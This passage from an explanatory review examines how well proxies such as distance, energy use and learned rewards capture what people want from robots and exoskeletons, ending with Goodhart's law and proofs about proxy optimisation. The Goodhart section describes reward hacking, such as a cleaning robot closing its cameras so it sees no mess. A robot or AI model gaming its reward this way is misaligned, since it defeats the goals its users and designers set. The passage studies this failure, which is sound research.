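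*RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) compared these metrics with the opinions of people who had shared a room with the robot. A small wheeled robot drove through eight situations, such as passing someone in a corridor or crossing a room while others walked across its path. It attempted each situation five times with each of eight versions of its planning software, for 320 runs. Motion-capture cameras tracked everyone, and thirty volunteers rated the robot from 1 to 5 for safety, friendliness, naturalness and how well it anticipated people's movements.

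Distance did reasonably well as a proxy for perceived safety. In the corridor, the planners that stayed further from the person tended to get higher safety ratings, and the published averages give a rank correlation of about 0.8 across the eight. Smoothness did worse. Two of the planners behaved as follows when two people crossed in front of the robot from the same side:

| Measure | Cautious planner (SFM-DWA) | Predictive planner (SFM-MPPI) |
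|---|---|---|
| Average distance to nearest person | 1.20 m | 1.00 m |
| Time to goal | 22.6 s | 11.4 s |
| Total turning | 3.4 radians | 3.8 radians |
| Safety rating | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Friendliness rating | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Naturalness rating | 1.3 | 3.7 |

Both planners include a penalty for disturbing people. The cautious one chooses its next velocity from a set of candidates, while the predictive one simulates many possible paths ahead. The cautious planner was slightly smoother when measured by total turning, but people found it far less natural. It kept stopping and starting, which doesn't add to total turning when the robot is moving in a straight line.

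With only five runs for each combination, most differences in the ratings could be due to chance. Only one result survived correction for the number of comparisons, and it fits the same pattern. At a narrow corner, the cautious planner kept the greatest average distance of all eight planners, 0.83 metres, but received the lowest possible naturalness rating, 1.0. It failed four of its five runs because it stopped in the turn just as a pedestrian appeared. The volunteers were all between 20 and 40 years old, and someone with a walking frame may well prefer a robot that stops.

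Two other studies tested the link between metrics and ratings directly. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people top-down animations of 24 real runs and asked them to rate unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and foresight. An algorithm then sorted the runs into two groups, once by the ratings and once by eleven metrics. The researchers compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for chance agreement. The index was −0.04 with all eleven metrics. The best of the 2,047 possible combinations of metrics reached 0.54, using average speed, social work per second (an estimate of how much the robot disturbs people's paths) and three measures of closeness. That figure is probably too high, because with so many combinations and only 24 runs, some will fit by luck. Time to goal was the only one of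 the eleven metrics that tracked perceived smoothness, and total turning again did not.

Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, used far more runs (4,402, mostly simulated). In their test set, people's scores had almost no correlation with total turning (0.05) and a modest one with whether the robot reached its goal (0.37). For the smallest distance between the robot and a person, the ordinary correlation, which measures a straight-line relation, was 0.01, but the rank correlation, which measures only whether more distance tends to go with higher scores, was 0.40. One would expect this difference if people stop caring past a certain distance, as some of the participants with the stove and the knives said they did.

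Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict people's scores from a whole run and a description of the robot's job. Its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.80, well above any standard metric. It also adjusted for circumstances, which no fixed distance rule can do. It gave the slowest runs scores close to zero when a restaurant robot was looking for a fire extinguisher, and it penalised high speed when a robot was carrying samples of a deadly virus.

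However, the network predicts what people think on average. Of 49 raters, 34 answered all the control questions. The researchers dropped eight of these for contradicting themselves and six for departing too far from the average opinion. Removing the inconsistent raters makes sense, but Ingrid could easily be among the six. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network's average error was 0.16 against individual scores and 0.05 against the average score for the control questions. Some of that difference is noise in single ratings, but some may be real disagreement between people, which a robot serving one of them needs to know about.

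### Checking a learned reward

When a robot infers a reward function from a person's choices, researchers can't check the result against the correct weights, because a real person can't supply them. Many experiments therefore use a simulated user, a program that answers the robot's questions according to weights the researchers chose. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) reviewed the measures used to evaluate reward learning in human-robot interaction, most of which fall into two classes. They showed, through a worst-case analysis and several examples, that both classes can fail to indicate how good the robot's learned behaviour is.

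Ana's mug shows how this can happen. A common check is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the learned weights point in the same direction as the true ones and 0 if they are at right angles. Two hypothetical robots, A and B, have tried to learn Ana's weights. Both know that the mug must end up on the table, so the comparison table gives only the other three weights.

| | Per second | Per point of noise | Per centimetre dragged | Similarity to Ana's weights | Delivery chosen |
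|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | Gentle |
| Robot A | −1.2 | −1.6 | 0 | 0.90 | Quick |
| Robot B | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.46 | Gentle |

Judged by similarity, Robot A looks like a much better learner, but it bangs the mug down. Robot B's estimate of Ana's preferences is badly wrong, but it still brings the mug the way she likes, at least when these are the two options. The similarity also depends on what the list includes. If it includes the twenty points for placing the mug, both robots score above 0.99.

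Researchers can instead score the robot's resulting behaviour by the true weights. Ana's quick delivery then earns 0.5 out of a possible 12, a low score that reflects how bad the delivery is. But if she gave 200 points rather than 20 for getting the mug onto the table, the quick delivery would earn 180.5 out of 192, or 94 per cent of the best possible score, even though she would feel exactly the same about the two deliveries. A percentage of the best possible score therefore means little unless something fixes the zero point of the reward scale.

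Another weakness of simulated users is that they agree with the researchers' reward by construction. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) start from a rough reward, such as a designer's guess, and train a network to add corrections to it from preferences between short clips of behaviour. In the main experiments, a program supplied the preferences by comparing the clips under a hidden true reward. The method worked well by that standard. On a button-pressing task, ordinary fine-tuning of a reward learned from demonstrations stalled at 20 per cent success, while adding corrections to the same reward reached 100 per cent.

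A person watching the clips might choose differently from the program. Suppose the hidden reward at each moment is minus the distance in centimetres between the gripper and the button. In one clip the gripper hovers five centimetres away for four moments, for a total, or return, of −20. In the other it starts 20 centimetres away and moves to 14, 8 and then 2, for a return of −44. The program selects the clip with the hovering gripper. Many people would prefer the one where the gripper approaches the button, since they judge a short clip partly by what they expect to happen next.

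Cao and colleagues present their starting reward as a way to keep learning stable under "noisy or irrational human feedback". That description makes sense for a labeller who picks the clip with the lower return if the aim is to press the button. But if the aim is to serve the labeller, the reward needs correcting. An experiment that counts only successful presses can't distinguish a labeller's error from a flaw in the reward.

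### Who should choose the metrics?

In *Measuring Progress in Robotics* (2019), the philosopher Vincent C. Müller calls it "measure-target confusion" when researchers mistake progress on a benchmark for progress towards what they want. He thinks robotics is especially prone to this because reproducible, comparable results have to be specific to a task and a setting, while roboticists want whole systems that cope with many settings. He wants better benchmarks, together with real-life tests and qualitative judgement.

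The case for benchmarks is that without them nobody can tell whether a new robot is better than an old one. Performance in social navigation depends on the planner, the sensors, the computer and the layout of the room, and Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues complain that evaluations can be biased towards the story a paper presents. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) accepts that well-conducted surveys are arguably the most meaningful measure, but also recommends a shared set of simple metrics because surveys are expensive and time-consuming. A shared test can also overturn assumptions. In the RESONATE experiments, two crowd models that simulators often use to move pedestrians were poor planners for a real robot when used on their own.

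π0.5 looked nearly finished by the standard count of completed tasks, but LIBERO-PeRM showed that the robot was not following people's requests. Once developers train on LIBERO-PeRM, however, its score can mislead in the same way, and the drop in score from familiar to unseen layouts shows how large the error could be.

Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, tried choosing metrics by consensus. Over three years they evaluated a robot that recommends books in a library, one that picks up litter in parks and one that sweeps a pedestrian underpass. The teams deploying the robots proposed metrics for task fulfilment, interaction quality, safety and economic viability. An interdisciplinary panel discussed these at a workshop, and the teams and the panel revised them as testing moved from controlled settings into public places. For the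 underpass, they rejected online surveys and interviews as core instruments and settled on a trust questionnaire and video showing how long people took to get past the robot.

Even when a metric was agreed, it was not always clear what a number meant. In a Munich park, the litter robot logged 219 items collected in 41 minutes. The panel had scattered 23 items in the test area, and counted 16 of them as collected and seven as missed. The log also included litter that was already in the park and some rotten leaves that the software mistook for cigarette butts. The robot missed most of the seven items because it was steering around people, so avoiding them lowered its cleaning score. In the underpass, the sweeper removed all ten coffee spills in the first test and spread the coffee around in the second, yet its speed rose slightly, from 13.5 to about 14 square metres a minute, so speed alone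 would have shown an improvement.

Memmesheimer and colleagues conclude that robots this varied should share a procedure for choosing and documenting metrics, with safety always among them, rather than a fixed list. This seems right for robots with such different jobs, though it loses much of the comparability that makes benchmarks useful. It also makes the choice of panel important. Their panel included roboticists, psychologists, safety experts and business economists, some of whom led the projects under test, but none of the people who walk through the underpass to catch a train.

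## Does saving a walker's energy give the walker the assistance they prefer?

Researchers have measured both a proxy and a preference in the same people using powered exoskeletons. A lower-limb exoskeleton is a motorised brace that helps turn the wearer's hip, knee or ankle in time with their steps. Designers usually adjust it to lower metabolic cost, the energy the wearer's body uses to walk. The wearer may also care about comfort, balance and not being pushed at the wrong moment.

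### Tuning a device on the person who wears it

Engineers describe the assistance by its strength and timing. Strength is a torque, or turning force, in newton metres. Timing is a percentage of the stride, which runs from one heel strike to the next strike of the same heel. If a stride lasts 1.1 seconds, one per cent is 11 milliseconds.

People respond differently to the same setting, so researchers often use human-in-the-loop optimisation, which tunes a device by repeatedly trying settings on a person and measuring or asking for the response:

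1. The researchers choose which parameters the device may vary and set safe limits for each.
2. The person walks while the device applies one setting.
3. The researchers record the response, usually metabolic cost.
4. A program updates its estimate of how good each setting would be, including settings that nobody has tried yet.
5. The program picks the next setting, and the cycle repeats until the planned trials are over.
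6. The researchers test the resulting setting against others.

The fifth step matters because a tired walker can try only a few dozen settings. In Bayesian optimisation, a common method, the program keeps a predicted score m(x) for each setting x and a measure c(x) of how uncertain that prediction is. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, choose the setting with the highest value of

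$$m(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,c(x)$$

where β controls how much the program favours settings it knows little about. Suppose it predicts that setting A will save 12 per cent of the walker's energy, with an uncertainty of 1, and that B will save 10 per cent, with an uncertainty of 4. If √β is 1, B wins by 14 to 13 and the walker tries something new. If √β is 0.25, A wins by 12.25 to 11. Liu and colleagues shrink β as the trials go on, so the program explores early and settles down later.

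### Why energy became the target

In *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?*, Medrano, Thomas and Rouse (2022) explain that researchers adopted metabolic cost because it is intuitive, measurable and supported by earlier research. If a motor does some of the muscles' work, the body should burn less energy. A laboratory can measure that without relying on anyone's opinion, but it can't measure comfort that way. People also tend to choose step widths that minimise their energy use, so a device that saves energy seems to help with something the body already does.

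To measure it, the walker wears a mask that records how much oxygen they take in and how much carbon dioxide they breathe out. Liu and colleagues calculate the power used per kilogram of body mass as

$$P = \frac{0.278\,\dot V_{O_2} + 0.075\,\dot V_{CO_2}}{m}$$

with the gases in millilitres per minute and the mass m in kilograms. A 70-kilogram walker who uses 1,000 millilitres of oxygen a minute and produces 850 of carbon dioxide is spending about 4.9 watts per kilogram. Researchers often subtract the rate for standing still, which leaves the net cost of walking.

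Breathing lags behind the muscles. Medrano and colleagues give the lag a time constant of 42 seconds, so after t seconds the breath reflects a share of $1 - e^{-t/42}$ of any change in effort, or 38 per cent after 20 seconds and 94 per cent after two minutes. Individual breaths also vary a lot. Researchers therefore have people walk for two or three minutes at each setting and fit a curve to the breaths to estimate where the rate will level off. Testing twenty settings takes at least 40 minutes of walking, which is a long time for someone who needs help to walk.

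### Preferences that did not follow energy

In *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, Young, Foss and colleagues (2017) expected people to prefer the exoskeleton settings that saved them energy. Ten healthy young adults walked on a treadmill wearing a hip exoskeleton driven by compressed air. Four settings helped with hip extension, which drives the thigh backwards, and four with hip flexion, which swings it forwards. Each setting started its push at a different point in the stride. In a ninth condition, the device supplied no power. Everyone walked for ten minutes in each condition, in random order, and indicated with head movements whether they preferred it to the previous one.

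All eight powered settings lowered average metabolic energy use relative to the unpowered device, but people's preferences were not significantly related to the differences in energy use (p = 0.752). Nine of the ten walkers preferred help with flexion, although help with extension tended to save more energy (8.4 per cent at the timing with the best average, against 6.1 per cent for flexion). The walkers did tend to prefer power to no power, and power usually saved them energy too.

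Young and colleagues concluded that asking users is a poor way to find the timing that saves the most energy. The same result implies that designers can't reliably find the timing wearers like by measuring energy. However, with ten people and only eight comparisons each, the experiment could easily have missed a weak relation between energy savings and preference. Wearers also had to compare each setting with their memory of the previous one.

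Individual results varied widely around the averages. Flexion assistance that began 30 per cent of the way through the stride cut one person's metabolic cost by about 22 per cent and raised another's by 6 per cent. A setting chosen for the average wearer could therefore suit some people badly even if everyone wanted only to save energy.

### Can walkers feel the saving?

People can base a preference on an energy saving only if they notice the saving or something that goes with it. Medrano and colleagues tested ten people in ankle exoskeletons whose assistance changed every two minutes. After each change, the walker signaled with a thumbs up or down whether walking now took more effort. Eight people gave 100 answers each over several days, and the other two gave 53 and 34.

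For each person, the researchers fitted a curve for the probability of answering "higher" when metabolic cost had changed by x per cent:

$$p(x) = 0.02 + \frac{0.96}{1 + e^{-bx}}$$

In the formula, the 0.02 allows for occasional slips, and b is larger for people who are more sensitive. With no change, the formula gives 50 per cent, a pure guess. The *just noticeable difference*, the change that a person judges correctly three times out of four, averaged 22.7 per cent. At that threshold, a walker would correctly judge a saving of 9.6 per cent, the average in exoskeleton studies over the previous decade, 61 per cent of the time. For a saving of 14 per cent, typical of the best devices, the formula gives about 66 per cent.

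Individual thresholds ranged from 6.4 to 69.9 per cent, and three of the ten people would probably have noticed the typical saving. The analysis assumed that no threshold could exceed 70 per cent, so the least sensitive person may have been even less sensitive than estimated.

Elliott Rouse worked on this experiment and several of the later ankle studies. In the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* (2023), he said that his field "overemphasizes testing with metabolic rate", because people are very insensitive to changes in it. This helps to explain the 2017 result, since most of the differences in metabolic rate between the powered settings were probably too small to feel. The wearers may have chosen for other reasons, without objecting to saving energy.

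A saving that people can't feel within two minutes may still be worth having. It might let someone walk noticeably further before needing a rest, which these short trials could not test. Medrano and colleagues also suggest that people may sense energy use without being conscious of it, citing experiments in which walkers changed their gait to save only about 5 per cent.

### Asking the wearer instead

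Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, did not optimize a numerical target. They wanted to make walking comfortable in Atalante, an exoskeleton with twelve powered joints built to let people with impaired legs walk without crutches, but nobody fully understood how its settings related to comfort. People also find it hard to reliably score such an unfamiliar way of moving, and can more easily say which of two walks they liked better.

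The CoSpar algorithm chooses from a library of ready-made gaits. It estimates how much the wearer likes each gait and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. Before each trial, it draws one plausible set of scores at random from these estimates and runs the gait with the highest score. A gait with a very uncertain estimate will sometimes score highest by chance, so the algorithm explores without a separate rule for doing so.

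The wearer then says whether this walk was better or worse than the last, or that they have no preference. They can also suggest a change, such as a longer step. CoSpar records a suggestion as a preference for the suggested gait over the one the wearer has just tried, and can give it less weight than a direct comparison. It then updates its scores with a model that allows for inconsistent answers. In a demonstration with three people, it tuned only step length, over 20 trials, and settled on a similar but distinct length for each.

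Comparisons are also quick. One case in *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* tuned four parameters of an experimental prosthesis for comfort instead of energy. The wearer tried five settings for 23 seconds at a time, in the order 1-2-3-4-5-1-3-5-2-4-1, and rated each as better or worse than the previous one. This order compares every pair of settings exactly once. It takes a little over four minutes, whereas measuring energy use for two minutes at each setting would take ten.

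A preference is a useful target only if people give much the same answer when asked again. Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) tested this in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* with 24 people without disabilities, half of whom already knew about exoskeletons. Each wore a pair of ankle exoskeletons and adjusted them on a touch screen that showed only a blank grid. Moving a finger along one axis changed the strength of the push, and along the other its timing, but nobody told the participants this. They took 105 seconds on average to settle on a preference.

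Preferred torque ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton metres across people. When the same person repeated the search, the results had a standard deviation of only 1.7, so most of the differences between people were real. The evidence for real differences is weaker for timing, where preferences covered about five percentage points of the stride and repeated searches by one person had a standard deviation of 1.5. Height and weight, which engineers often use to set these devices, had no effect on what people preferred, according to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022). New users came to prefer stronger assistance as the experiment went on, so a setting from someone's first session may not suit them for long.

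In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, Lee, Shetty and colleagues (2023) had a program propose the settings, since four parameters don't fit on a grid. According to *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, the program generated variations on assistance profiles that earlier users had liked, and a neural network trained on those users' data ranked the variations. The wearer then compared a highly ranked profile with their own previous choice, and each answer led to new candidates. Starting from other people's preferences saves time, but finding a setting that suits someone with unusual tastes may take longer.

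### How much energy a preferred setting saves

The experiments by Ingraham and by Lee did not measure how the preferred settings affected metabolic energy use. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this for a hip exoskeleton in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*. Their eleven participants were healthy, about 23 years old on average, and had never worn an exoskeleton. While walking on a treadmill, they used a thumbstick to adjust four timings until they felt they had found their preferred assistance. The exoskeleton's peak torque stayed at 12 newton metres, about 17 per cent of the hip's own peak torque in normal walking.

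Participants took 10.9 minutes on average to tune the settings themselves, and at most 16.2. A typical participant tried about 30 settings for about 19 seconds each, though one tried 111. An earlier study that used breath measurements to tune only two parameters took four times as long. That comparison somewhat overstates the time saved by self-tuning, because the earlier procedure continued after it had found a good setting. Schäfer and colleagues estimate that self-tuning took about half the time the earlier procedure needed to converge.

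Preferences varied widely, with some timings differing between people by up to 22.5 per cent of a stride. The averages, however, were close to the timings that three earlier studies had found by minimising metabolic cost in other people:

| Event in the assistance | Average preferred timing (% of stride) | Timings that minimised energy in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from flexion to extension | 95.3 | 92.2 and 96.0 |
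| Peak of extension help | 20.0 | 10.2 and 21.1 |
| Switch from extension to flexion | 44.2 | 32.6 and 38.7 |
| Peak of flexion help | 68.1 | 65.9 and 75.3 |

Only the timing participants chose for the switch from extension to flexion falls outside the earlier results. Everyone began with that switch set late and tended to move it earlier, towards the energy-saving values, but on average they stopped short of those values. They may have preferred the timing they chose, or they may have stopped searching too soon, since some participants explored a timing in only one direction from its starting value. Schäfer and colleagues think the starting point had little influence, because participants ended up with such different settings.

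Nobody had asked the participants to save energy, but their preferred settings cut net metabolic cost by 16.6 per cent on average compared with wearing the unpowered device, from 3.9 to 3.3 watts per kilogram. Individual savings ranged from 12.2 to 21.6 per cent.

The researchers then moved each timing by 4 and by 8 per cent of a stride in both directions, one timing at a time, and found no significant change in the energy saving. In all but two of these tests, they could also show statistically that the average saving stayed within five percentage points of the original. If timing really affects energy use that little, wearers can choose among quite different timings without losing much of the saving, and optimising energy more precisely would do little to identify the one they like. But breath measurements are noisy and there were only eleven participants, so the researchers may have missed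 smaller effects. Moving several timings together might also have made a clear difference. The experiment also didn't find each participant's own energy-optimal setting, so it doesn't show how much of the possible saving, if any, they gave up by following their preference.

Schäfer and colleagues also used a four-item questionnaire to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own movements. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell from 0.80 in the unpowered device to 0.49 with the preferred assistance, and only one participant felt more in control with the power on. Measuring energy would not have revealed this. Asking participants which assistance they preferred would not have either, because nobody asked whether they would rather walk without any. Schäfer and colleagues expect that the loss of control might shrink with practice, since newcomers have not yet learned to anticipate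 the device. They compared only assisted and unassisted walking, so we don't know whether a different assisted setting would have felt better or worse.

### Counting the burden of the device

A saving measured against an unpowered exoskeleton includes energy that the walker spends only because they are wearing one. Schäfer and colleagues estimated that their 16.6 per cent would be 13.1 per cent against walking without the device. The difference was larger for Liu and colleagues, who also tuned a hip exoskeleton by preference:

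| | Saving against the unpowered device | Saving against no device |
|---|---|---|
| Treadmill, three speeds | 14.5–15.4% | 8.6–13.0% |
| Outdoor route of 800 metres | 8.6% | 4.5% |

Five healthy people who already knew the device took part in the tuning. The program varied six parameters, and each person made 20 comparisons. In later tests against random profiles, people chose the optimised profile 90.7 per cent of the time. The tuning clearly found something they liked, but a random profile is a weak comparison. People also chose the random profile more often when it was similar to the optimised one. Only two or three people took part in the trials that measured energy, muscle activity and heart rate, so the savings are rough estimates.

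The program also counts every "no preference" as one vote for each option, which raises its confidence that the two are equally good. But someone who can't choose between a steady push and a gentle one may not regard them as equal, as with Ingrid's two ways of getting dressed.

Medrano, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *The economic value of augmentative exoskeletons and their assistance*, asked wearers to put a price on the whole experience. Sixteen people bid in repeated auctions to be paid for walking uphill for two minutes at a time. Each secretly bid the least they would accept, and the lowest bidder walked and was paid the second-lowest bid. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid one's true price. If a walker's true price is 75 cents, asking for a dollar may lose her a turn that would have paid 90 cents, and asking for 50 cents may leave her walking for 60.

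Among the ten people whose bids allowed the comparison, the assistance alone was worth 33.8 per cent, but wearing the unpowered device had a value of −31.8 per cent. For all sixteen, the powered exoskeleton was worth 5.8 per cent more than walking without it, which was not significantly different from zero. Some gained a lot, while others would have wanted more money to walk in it than without it. Most wearers valued the assistance, but the device's weight and discomfort offset most of that value. A breath measurement covers only energy, whereas a bid can reflect the assistance, the discomfort and anything else the wearer minds, though it still depends on what people notice during a short walk.

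### Leaving the trade-off open

If a walker cares about both energy and comfort, a designer can combine them in a weighted sum. *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy* tuned ankle exoskeletons for older adults with fixed weights on speed and energy. Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, object that a weighted sum requires researchers to know the wearer's trade-off before fitting begins. The trade-off may also change with the situation, as Ana's might when she is late for a train.

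They look instead for the *Pareto set*. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto set contains every setting that no other setting dominates. Take four invented settings:

| Setting | Energy saved | Comfort, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0% | 4.5 |
| Medium | 8% | 4 |
| Strong | 15% | 2.5 |
| Badly timed | 5% | 2 |

Medium saves more energy than the badly timed setting and is more comfortable, so the program can discard the badly timed setting whatever the wearer's priorities are. Among the other three options, saving more energy means less comfort, so the best one depends on how the wearer weighs the two, and a fixed weight would make that choice for them. Strong is best if the wearer values a point of comfort as much as a 3 per cent energy saving, Medium is best at 6 per cent, and switching the device off is best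 at 20 per cent.

Janwani and colleagues tuned the separate strengths of hip flexion and extension help, and the delay before the push. Three healthy people each tried 24 settings, for three minutes per setting. Sessions lasted three to four hours, including the final tests. The program modelled energy and comfort separately and drew new weights for the two at random in each round to explore different trade-offs.

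A tablet prompted participants for a comfort rating once a minute, and they could answer once or use later prompts to change their answer. In pilot tests, people had often changed their minds during a trial. The program stores repeated answers as noisy readings of a single comfort level. If someone answers 2 and later 4, it treats their comfort as about 3, although they may have meant the 4 to replace the 2.

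One participant, who was new to the device, was most comfortable with it switched off but used the least energy with flexion help close to its maximum. The other newcomer also found low torque most comfortable. The third, who had worn the device before, found strong assistance both comfortable and efficient. All three disliked long delays, which also wasted energy. Experience may explain why comfort and saving energy conflicted less for the third participant, but one experienced wearer isn't enough to separate the effect of practice from other differences between people.

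In follow-up walks, the program correctly predicted which of two settings would be more comfortable or more efficient in 17 of 18 cases. Two of the three settings compared for each person came from opposite ends of the Pareto set, where the differences should be easiest to predict. Comfort is also only part of preference, since a wearer may accept some discomfort to feel steady. But the method leaves the final choice among the remaining settings to the wearer.

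Saving energy does not reliably give walkers the assistance they prefer, but the two goals do not conflict. In the 2017 study, people mostly chose power over no power, and power usually saved them energy. In Schäfer and colleagues' study, everyone saved energy at the setting they liked. Energy seems more useful for ruling out clearly bad settings than for choosing among good ones. This evidence comes from small groups of mostly young people without walking impairments. For Ingrid, who is 84, a 10 per cent saving might make it possible to walk to the dining room and back, or a push at the hip might frighten her into leaving the device in the cupboard.

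## When does optimising a proxy leave the person worse off?

A proxy can miss much of what a person wants without harming them, as energy use seemed to do in the exoskeleton experiments. Harm becomes more likely when a robot optimises the proxy hard. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi credit Keith Hoskin with reformulating Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it (*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, 2025).

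"Worse off" needs a point of comparison. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a base policy, the ordinary behaviour that designers have in mind when they choose a proxy. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under that behaviour. The proxy fails if optimising it earns less true reward than the base policy. In simulated traffic, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes, because cars driven in the usual way go faster when traffic flows well. In all four realistic settings they tested, including blood glucose control, optimising the proxy broke the correlation and earned less true reward than the base policy. They chose settings in which this failure was likely, so the result doesn't show how common it is.

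### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest score also selects for error. Suppose Ana's robot tries thirty ways of delivering her mug and keeps the one she rated highest. That delivery was probably good, but Ana was probably also in a good mood. If her moods vary as much as the deliveries do, a delivery she rated two points above average is really about one point better than average, so she still benefits, but by less than her rating suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every inexact measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, since Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far to discount a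 high score.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads outside the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. Ingrid prefers the laundry robot to pass at two metres rather than half a metre, but a robot that earns points for every extra metre will wait at the far end of the corridor instead of delivering her towels. A sensor's limits can cause the same problem. If the robot loses points for noise but its microphone reads no higher than 80 decibels, it loses no more points for getting louder than that.

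In *causal* Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Careful deliveries take longer, so an engineer might reward long ones. The robot could then wait in the hall for ten seconds and bang the mug down as before. A robot may also be able to set the measure directly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a well-known example from 2016 in which a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess closes its cameras.

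*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone else with their own aims. Suppose Ben's robot gives his son a minute of screen time for every toy he puts away, and the boy tips out the toy box so he can earn more by putting the toys away again. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The cleaning robot could do something similar by making messes to clean up, although calling that adversarial means treating the robot as an agent with its own goal.

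How much harm a measure's errors do depends partly on how large they can get. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They model optimisation by keeping only cases where M exceeds a threshold m, and then raising m. If G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more, the average goal among the remaining cases grows roughly as

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

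where a is the variance of G, b is the variance of ξ, and c is their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the goal rises by 0.8 for each point on the threshold. The correlation between M and G among the remaining cases shrinks towards zero, but pushing the measure still helps. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign.

The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where the largest errors tend to occur when the goal is low, and the average goal falls towards zero as the threshold rises. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had already distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and proved that the tail of the error determines which one applies. Suppose a camera-based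 score is usually off by a few points but occasionally gives full marks to a smashed mug. A robot that picks the best of ten deliveries will probably never encounter that error, but a robot that searches through a million simulated deliveries probably will.

### An accurate measure that leaves something out

A proxy can also do harm when every measurement is exact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. A state is a list of attribute values, s = (s₁, …, s_L). The person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. The proxy rises with each of the J attributes it includes and ignores the others. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if

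$$C(s) \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad s_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i$$

where the cost C also rises with every attribute and b_i is a floor, the lowest value that attribute i can take. Finally, they assume complete optimisation, which means that the robot keeps going until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

Theorem 1 concerns where the robot ends up. If the state settles at some s*, then every attribute k that the proxy leaves out is at its floor:

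$$s^*_k = b_k$$

If quiet were still above its floor, the robot could give up a little of it, use the freed resources to increase speed, and raise the proxy, so it would not have finished optimising.

Suppose Ana's robot tidies her kitchen every evening. She cares about speed, thoroughness, quiet and finding things where she expects them. Her utility is the sum of these four values. None can be negative, and their squares can sum to at most 100. The robot can measure only speed and thoroughness, so the proxy is the sum of those two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same formulas for a system that recommends content, with advertising revenue and community well-being among the attributes.

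| Speed | Thoroughness | Quiet | Familiar placement | Proxy | Ana's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises with each row of the table. Ana's utility rises at first, because a slow and careless robot can gain a point of speed by giving up only about a seventh of a point of quiet. At (5, 5, 5, 5), gaining a point of speed means giving up one point of quiet, and no feasible state is better for her. By (7, 7, 1, 1), each further point of speed reduces quiet by about seven points. The last step raises the proxy by only 1 per cent and lowers her utility by almost two points.

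Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this change with a quantity they call sensitivity,

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

which is how much utility a small increase in attribute i adds for each unit of resources it uses. In Ana's kitchen it is 1/(2s_i). At the start it is 0.5 for speed and 0.07 for quiet, so shifting effort to speed pays. In the third row the two figures have changed places.

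### When the loss has no limit

Ana can't lose very much, because quiet and placement can't fall below zero and the robot still delivers 14.14 points of speed and thoroughness. If the robot had started at (1, 1, 1, 9.85), with a utility of 12.85, optimising the proxy to the end would even have left her better off, though well short of 20.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions for a loss without limit. Consider the set of states that are affordable and worth at least u to the person:

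$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

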